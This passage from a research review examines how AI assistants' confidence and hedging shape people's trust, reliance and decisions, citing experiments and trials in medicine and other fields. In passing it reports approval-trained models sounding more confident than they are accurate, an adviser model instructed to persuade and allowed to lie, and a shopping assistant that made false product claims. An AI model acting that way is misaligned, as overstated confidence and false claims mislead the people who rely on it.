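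*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty for the answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

### How advice changes people's confidence in themselves

Advice can also make people more confident in their own knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any of them. They chose details that the study's AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

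In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across all the conditions in which people were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

In one of the experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, people without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, while people with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. Comparing confidence with accuracy is rough here because the ratings weren't probabilities, but the 66-point gap among people with AI is too large for the scale to explain.

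Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In the paid conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In that same experiment, payment left confidence at 73.5 with AI, against 37.7 without it. These are the results of the next one, which reminded people of the payment before every question:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
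| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without it, and overrode the AI more often. They still declined far too rarely. At these rates, people lost about 6 cents per question on average with AI and half a cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase declining less among people with access to AI, but the increase was similar in both groups. The pattern also held when the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries often do in search engines.

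Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures don't show whether people are better or worse off using AI in general. When an assistant is usually right, it would usually be sensible to give its answer instead of "I don't know", and the researchers note that GPT-5.5 and other recent models often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments show that people become much more willing to commit to an answer when one is available, even if it is wrong.

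Confidence can also rise when the advice is mostly sound. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly gave some of them a GPT-4 plan with one key step deliberately removed. Those who received a plan became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step, although people who rely on advice may also be less careful to begin with.

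### When a hedge with no information helps

If plain answers make people too sure, assistants could hedge more. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *I'm Not Sure, But*, with 404 people answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and most also saw an AI search engine's replies, four of which were right. For some groups, the researchers began half the replies with a hedge, chosen at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the reply was right.

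| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People who saw impersonal hedges were less likely than those who saw first-person ones to attribute the doubt to the system's own limits (7% versus 21%), and more likely to attribute it to conflicting sources or a hard question.

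Even random hedges helped because people were following an AI that was right half the time when they could have done better by themselves. Of the participants without AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw unhedged replies. On the questions the AI got right, people without it were still right 77.9% of the time.

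These figures give a rough idea of when a hedge is worth heeding. Someone who follows an answer with probability $p$ of being right is right with probability $p$. If they ignore it and search for themselves, and do as well as the group without AI, they are right with probability

$$0.779\,p + 0.647\,(1-p).$$

Searching is better only when $p$, the assistant's chance of being right, is below about 75%. When $p$ is 50%, searching raises a person's chance of being right to 71%, but when $p$ is 90%, searching lowers it to 77%. Random hedges helped people using a poor AI, but on questions like these, with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would do harm by driving people away from good answers. The cut-off also depends on how accurate the check is. A nurse on the night line would presumably be right far more often than an amateur with a search engine, so even mild doubt could justify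 a call for the woman with the blood test.

Hedging also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges). This result is consistent with raters' dislike of hedges.

### Hedges that mark the errors

In a September 2026 experiment, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley separated the wording of a hedge from its placement (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*). They showed 210 participants recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what it does. The participants judged each of the AI's moves from its message and said whether they would accept it. About 36% of the moves were right.

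| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. In the third row, the researchers used the answer key to hedge only the wrong moves. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of these moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. People who never saw the board did about as well as those who did.

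Real assistants have no answer key, so the fourth row is closer to practice. In that row, the researchers added the same hedge whenever the AI's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were spread widely enough. This marked 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedges placed at random would have been nearly as precise, since about 64% of all the moves were wrong. The researchers' hedges brought no reliable gain. Acceptance of the marked wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the 13 marked right moves fell from 87% to 49%.

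The AI sounded about equally unsure in both versions, with average ratings of 59 and 57 out of 100, so the difference came from where the hedges were placed. The participants were judging recorded puzzle moves with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages may not carry over to advice about health or money. The placement of hedges should still matter there, because a reader who can't check an answer can't tell whether a hedge is warranted.

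### What a hedge must do

A hedge can improve a choice only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and the reader takes it as doubt about this particular answer. It also has to lower the reader's confidence enough to make checking worthwhile, and the reader needs a useful way to check.

Even a well-placed hedge can't suit everyone, because it has a single cut-off and readers differ in how sure they need to be before relying on an answer. If an answer is 95% likely to be right, "I'm not sure, but" might put off a reader who needs 90%, while a plain statement would mislead one who needs 99%. A percentage would serve both if they read it as the chance of being right, but some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed did not read it that way.

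In the second row of the puzzle table, a precise description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, although it didn't make the AI sound any less confident. The description gave people something to compare with what they already knew, and this may work alongside a hedge. An assistant could do the same for the woman by replying that the result can usually wait, unless she has kidney disease or takes a drug that raises potassium. She may know whether either is true of her, even though the assistant doesn't.

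## What happens to decisions when people use an assistant repeatedly

A reply that sounds too sure can spoil one choice. The larger worry is that an assistant trained to look confident makes people's decisions worse the longer they use it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Training on human approval favours answers that look confident.
2. The confidence those answers convey is higher than their accuracy.
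3. People rely on it.
4. Experience does not correct them.
5. People lose more this way than they gain from the assistant's better answers.

The evidence for the first three premises is fairly good: reward models give hedged answers lower scores, post-trained models are mostly overconfident, and readers assume that an unhedged answer is a confident one. But these premises describe only a person's first encounter with an assistant. If people were fooled for a week and then learned to discount the tone, the harm would be small. Even lasting overreliance could be worth accepting if the assistant were right much more often. The argument therefore depends on the last two premises.

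### When people see the outcome every time

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested the fourth premise with a game of 50 rounds. In each round, players saw a question about an obscure capital city and an AI's answer, worded with confidence or doubt. Players gained a point if they relied on a right answer, lost one if they relied on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked it up. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on the AI would end with zero points. Players got feedback on their choice after every round.

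Each version of the game had 25 players. In the calibrated version, right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, and people chose correctly 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but worded confidently. People chose correctly in 76% of those 20 rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, although by then the wording always matched whether the answer was right. In the underconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were right but hedged. People chose correctly in 66% of those 20 rounds but in 98% of the last 30.

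The 76% matters less than it seems because nearly all of that loss was unavoidable. A player who trusted every confident answer and looked up every hedged one would have been right in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%. The 86% is better evidence because the same rule would have scored 100% in the last 30 rounds.

People who had seen the confident errors relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in a separate test without feedback. If half the later answers were hedged, this reliance explains less than five of the missing 14 points. The rest must have come from people looking up confident answers that were right.

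Under the game's rules, this caution was a mistake. About two-thirds of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were right, and relying on an answer gained points on average whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer had lost players nine points instead of one, the same caution would have been sensible. The experiment shows that a few early errors have a lasting effect on behaviour, but whether that effect is harmful depends on the stakes. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying.

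*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which people saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. People judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then saw the result. For one group, the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy throughout. For another, the AI gave only wrong answers in rounds 11 to 15, with 70% to 100% confidence, followed by 45 ordinary rounds.

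Those five errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5, the share of correct judgments from 89% to 78%, and earnings after the errors from 5.2 cents a round to 4.0. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced trust less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents a round. This differs from the capital-city game, where underconfidence did no lasting harm.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

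| Confident errors | Total earned from round 19 on | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgments after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect on the bets. After five errors, people's ability to judge when the AI was right had nearly recovered by the last 20 rounds, but their bets had not. Assuming bets of all sizes were equally likely to be right, about four-fifths of this group's remaining losses came from betting too little.

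The distrust also spread across topics. When the confident errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, people bet nearly a cent less on that kind of question and about half a cent less on the other kind.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time, so the five bad rounds contained more wrong answers as well as worse-calibrated confidence, and some of the lost trust may be an ordinary response to a run of errors. But people who saw five right answers with low confidence also earned less afterwards, so miscalibration seems to do some harm by itself. Dhuliawala and colleagues add that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between bursts might weaken the effect.

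### When nobody tells them

Both games showed people afterwards whether the advice was right, which is called outcome feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four preregistered experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

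The researchers told the language model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the person felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third experiment, it was about the question the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows how often people ended up with the adviser's answer.

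| Last question | Feedback | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Person unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Person sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Person sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to trust the reliable adviser more than the unreliable one when they got feedback, but not without it, where the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Even with feedback, people who felt unsure followed an adviser 61% of the time when it had just been wrong four times in a row. Given how unsure they were, they would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance.

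In that conversation, the adviser argued for a false answer, and 67% of these people gave up a correct belief they had been about 95% sure of. The adviser's good record made its one error more persuasive. Deferring was not foolish, though. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and an adviser with four right answers out of four seemed more likely to be correct. Feedback therefore protects people from a bad assistant much better than from a good assistant's rare mistakes.

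People without feedback had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser argued against their answer, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet rejecting a false claim did not make them warier of the adviser later. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed it just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

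Reliance on the model mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, people who disagreed with the model in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. By the last conversation, people switched 90% of the time if the model had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time.

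Unlike ordinary assistants, the model was instructed to persuade as effectively as it could and was allowed to lie, so these findings may not fully apply to them. The experiments consisted of five short chats in one session, with no money at stake, and most participants were students. They also didn't vary how confident the adviser sounded, so they test whether people notice an unreliable adviser but not whether overconfidence makes one harder to notice. Still, people who can't identify an adviser that is always wrong are unlikely to notice one that is right 75% of the time and sounds 95% sure.

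The fourth premise therefore covers two harms. A few confident errors make people ignore later good advice if they see the outcomes, but they keep following bad advice if they don't. An assistant could cause both harms to the same person, who might stop trusting it on restaurant opening hours, where errors show up at once, but keep trusting it on tax law, where errors may take years to appear.

### How much people learn from each outcome

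Even people who see every outcome may learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

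Suppose someone believes that an assistant is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, but it is actually right 75% of the time. After 20 more answers with feedback, 15 of them right, Bayes' rule puts their belief at (9 + 15)/(10 + 20) = 80%. If their belief moved only half as far, it would be at about 85%. If a mistake loses them five times what a right answer gains, they should act on an answer only if they think it is at least 83% likely to be right. At 85% they would keep acting on the assistant's answers, although the full update would have led them to stop.

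The average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data in August and found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs did not change after feedback. When beliefs did change, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule requires. People were more likely to change their stated belief when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

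Some people never changed their stated belief about the AI's accuracy during the 30 trials. Their beliefs stayed about 30 percentage points away from its real accuracy, while everyone else's gap narrowed from about 31 points to 21. Both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes. But Biswas and colleagues warn that people's beliefs may have changed even when their stated answers did not, because they may round their answers or not bother to report small changes. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that feedback often doesn't change what people report, but weaker evidence that they fail to learn from it.

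In the original experiment, people also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. These beliefs mainly determined whether people used the AI's answer. Someone who has found an assistant excellent at correcting emails may therefore trust it too much at first when asking about potassium.

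Feedback in real life is worse than in any of these experiments, where errors were common and came to light immediately. Suppose the woman with the blood test asks ten medical questions over several years, and answers of this kind are right 98% of the time. There is an 82% chance that all ten are right, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such a record would make her easier to persuade the next time. But if a mistake would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, skipping the call makes sense only if such answers are right at least 99% of the time, and she can't distinguish 98% from 99% on the basis of ten correct answers.

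Her choice also affects what she learns. If she goes to hospital and the doctors treat her at once, she may never learn whether waiting would have been safe. Experience probably does correct people when they choose often and see the results quickly, as when booking restaurants, but the fourth premise looks right for rare and serious choices.

### Weeks, months and the loss of skill

Very little of this evidence covers more than an hour. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, so they cannot show whether their effects last (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*).

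The longer studies are only partly reassuring. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how they interacted with the model came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. This suggests that one-session experiments can miss such changes, though five days is still short. De Jong describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising that it was imperfect. Another study followed chess players using AI feedback, and whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. Both groups were experts, and chess players find out fairly soon whether a move was bad, so these studies are a poor guide to what happens when someone asks about an unfamiliar illness.

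de Jong also notes that such studies measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still do the task without it. This matters for the argument because a person's own skill is what they use to catch errors. If it declines, they have less to check the assistant against, and deferring to it becomes the sensible choice more often.

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians get worse without AI after having used it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three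 months before their centres introduced the software and 22.4% in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points would be serious, but the study had no comparison group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the same time.

A trial published in June found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

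| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so there was no clear evidence that the software had changed the doctors' own skill.

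This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. And the Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres used it routinely, which may affect attention differently from losing access to AI altogether. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even reported that trainees who had learned with such software later performed better, but the study covered only six doctors.

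Loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven. This software is also only loosely comparable to a chatbot, because it marks a spot on a screen for a trained doctor to inspect and doesn't explain in fluent sentences why the spot is harmless.

### Do the losses exceed the gains?

The fifth premise is the weakest because post-training makes assistants more accurate as well as more confident, so a person who follows a better assistant too readily may still be better off. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people who accept everything an accurate system recommends can perform well without telling its good advice from its bad.

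Suppose assistant A is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence, while assistant B is right 80% of the time but states 95% confidence. As before, acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses $H$, and people act when the stated confidence is above their action threshold. The last column shows B's answers with the stated confidence corrected to 80%.

| Cost of being wrong, $H$ | Threshold | A: 70% right, claims 70% | B: 80% right, claims 95% | B's answers, claiming 80% |
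|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 94% | 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $H$ be the cost of a mistake divided by the gain from a right answer. The overconfident assistant, B, is better than A when $H$ is below 4 and worse when $H$ is between 4 and 19. Above 19, even a claimed 95% chance of being right is too low to act on, so neither assistant changes the user's decision. But if B gives a plain answer that the user takes as certain, the user will act on it even then. With $H$ at 99, acting would lose, on average, 19 times the gain from a right answer.

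Whether B does more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of decisions. If every decision has an $H$ of either 1 or 9, B does better than A as long as more than five in six have an $H$ of 1. People ask assistants about many small things, so B may well improve the average decision. But a few serious mistakes can outweigh many small gains. One decision with an $H$ of 99, based on a plain answer, cancels the advantage from 95 decisions with an $H$ of 1.

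Overstated confidence could even help people who discount good advice. In a 2022 study cited by Dhuliawala and colleagues, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou concluded that uncalibrated models can improve the joint performance of people and AI. One possible reason is that someone who treats a stated confidence of 90% as 75% might do better if shown 97%. But the study did not look at what happens over time, and exaggeration could become less effective once people see the errors.

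In the last 20 rounds of the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors bet 5.3 cents on average. With bets that small, perfect judgment would have earned them 5.3 cents a round. People who had seen no confident errors earned about the same with judgments that were right 92% of the time. Better answers could have raised the first group's earnings above 5.3 cents only if those answers led them to bet more again.

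Much of the disagreement about the fifth premise comes from the choice of comparison. An overconfident assistant is often an improvement on a less accurate one, so under that comparison the premise may be false for most users. But an overconfident assistant never does better in the table than one that gives the same answers with calibrated confidence, and it sometimes does much worse. This second comparison is fairer for judging a reward, because the experiments with calibration rewards found that calibrated confidence reduces accuracy little or not at all, at least where an answer key exists. It supports a weaker conclusion than the original, which is that rewarding assistants for appearing confident makes decisions worse than they need to be, though not necessarily worse than they were before.

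No published experiment seems to have tested even this weaker conclusion directly. A direct test would involve giving people one of two assistants, identical except that only one was rewarded in training for confident-looking answers, and following their decisions for weeks or months. The link between the training reward and worse decisions over time is inferred by combining experiments on reward models with experiments on people who used simulated or specially instructed AIs.

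The closest test is a shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which real people made worse purchases with an assistant trained on immediate approval than with one trained on hindsight feedback. But training on immediate approval encouraged false claims about products as well as a confident tone, so the worse purchases may not be due to tone alone. Participants also did not return to shop again, so the experiment didn't measure the effects of repeated use.

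## Human alone, AI alone or both: results in medicine, law and finance

Finding out who decides best requires testing people alone, the assistant alone, and people using the assistant. Many studies leave one of these out. A study that compares only people with and without the assistant can show whether it helps them, but not whether to delegate the decision, because the assistant might do even better alone. If people and the assistant are only tested separately, the results show which does better alone, but not whether a person using the assistant would catch its mistakes or overrule its right answers.

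Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On two of them the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On reviews, people would have done better to accept all the AI's answers, even though the AI added 14 percentage points there and 9 on birds. Without the middle column, the AI looks more useful for reviews than for birds.

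The combined result depends on how well people settle disagreements with the AI. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, exactly one of them is right on about 48% of the reviews, and in 69% of those cases it is the AI. A person therefore improves on the AI only by settling more than 69% of these disagreements correctly. The overall accuracy, also 69%, implies that people settled about 60% correctly. With the birds, people would have settled 61% correctly by always trusting themselves, and the result implies that they settled about 86% correctly.

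### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all with the three arms. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse:

| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
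|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is a reason not to expect much from displaying a percentage. But it is weak evidence against the value of calibration, because the analysis compared experiments that displayed confidence with ones that didn't, regardless of whether the confidence was accurate.

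Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. An October 2026 update covers only generative AI. In it, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) found nearly the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked 30 more and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks were small, but the update's agreement with the earlier analysis, which was done by hand, is reassuring.

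Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone. The other 397 can be used to judge whether to give people an assistant, but not whether to leave the decision to it.

Comparing the combination with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher score may partly reflect luck. If the human and the AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent results, the higher average will be about 0.08 above their true level on average. This bias explains only a small part of a shortfall of 0.35. A more practical problem is that someone deciding whether to delegate has to know beforehand whether the human or the AI is better.

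If the 2024 pattern holds, people with AI will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks as models improve. But results varied enormously between experiments, and the averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. These averages are a reason to compare people alone, AI alone and both together in medicine, law and finance, but they can't replace that comparison.

### Doctors with an assistant

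In 2024, Goh and colleagues published the best-known medical study comparing doctors alone, AI alone and the two together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians, 24 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Experts scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the median for GPT-4 alone was 92%.

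The margin of error on the doctors' 2-point gain runs from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it after adjustment, with a margin from 2 to 30. This lead came from a secondary analysis, so its direction is better established than its size. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a model that writes everything out will earn points that a doctor with nine minutes per case misses.

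Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may not have benefited more because they wrote poor prompts, held on to a first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they tested none of these explanations. Later work bears on one possibility, that doctors told the model too little. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* sorted doctors' chat logs from two randomised trials by whether the doctor pasted in the whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries. None of the four types scored higher than the others.

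A doctor who pastes the whole case into the model gives it about as much information as it has when working alone. If those doctors did no better, the problem was more likely how they used the replies than what they told the model. But the doctors chose their own approach, so those who pasted in the whole case may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial also doesn't show that an overconfident model misled anyone.

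The same review describes a trial with a better result, in which 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the gain.

Beginners can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. A student with no diagnosis in mind loses little by deferring to the model, but an experienced doctor has a first impression to defend, which is sometimes right.

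### A trial with real patients

Tests on written cases don't measure what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

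Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0% in the other group. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with GPT-4o, but this difference could be due to chance. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

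The assistance did improve some of the work. Experts more often rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, and patients spent slightly less on antibiotics.

A panel of Kenyan doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, which signalled a serious problem. They judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

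So when something went wrong after a red alert, the clinician had usually not followed sound advice. This is underreliance, the opposite of what happened in most of the laboratory experiments described earlier. One difference is that these clinicians had written down their view before the alert appeared.

The trial doesn't show that GPT-4o should have decided, because no arm tested this and the model had only the information that clinicians had gathered from questions and examinations and typed in. Following every red alert would also have meant acting on 42 pieces of questionable advice per 1,000. Patient outcomes are a weak measure of decision quality here, since most patients in primary care get better even after a poor decision. That is why the panel could object to most of the responses while only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure.

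People and AI can do better together when nobody has to choose between their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and models made different mistakes. Doctors therefore know things that the models miss, and much of that knowledge is lost when a doctor only accepts or rejects a single answer. A patient at home has no group of doctors whose diagnoses could be combined.

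### Members of the public

Many people consult an assistant before seeing a clinician. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how 1,298 people in the UK decided what medical care to seek. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, as if it were happening to them. They chose between five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

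The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. Their users did not:

| | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies to participants | 66% to 73% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

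On average, the models scored about 26 points lower in conversation than when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. The models also caused some of the drop. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in almost the same words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

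At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A reliable sign of the AI's confidence might have helped participants choose, but the trial didn't test that. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which shows that tone can affect a decision, but not how often it did in the trial.

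By contrast, the models' own answers on the choice of care were poor. The models alone picked the right level in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. A user who described everything perfectly and always followed the model's advice would still have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

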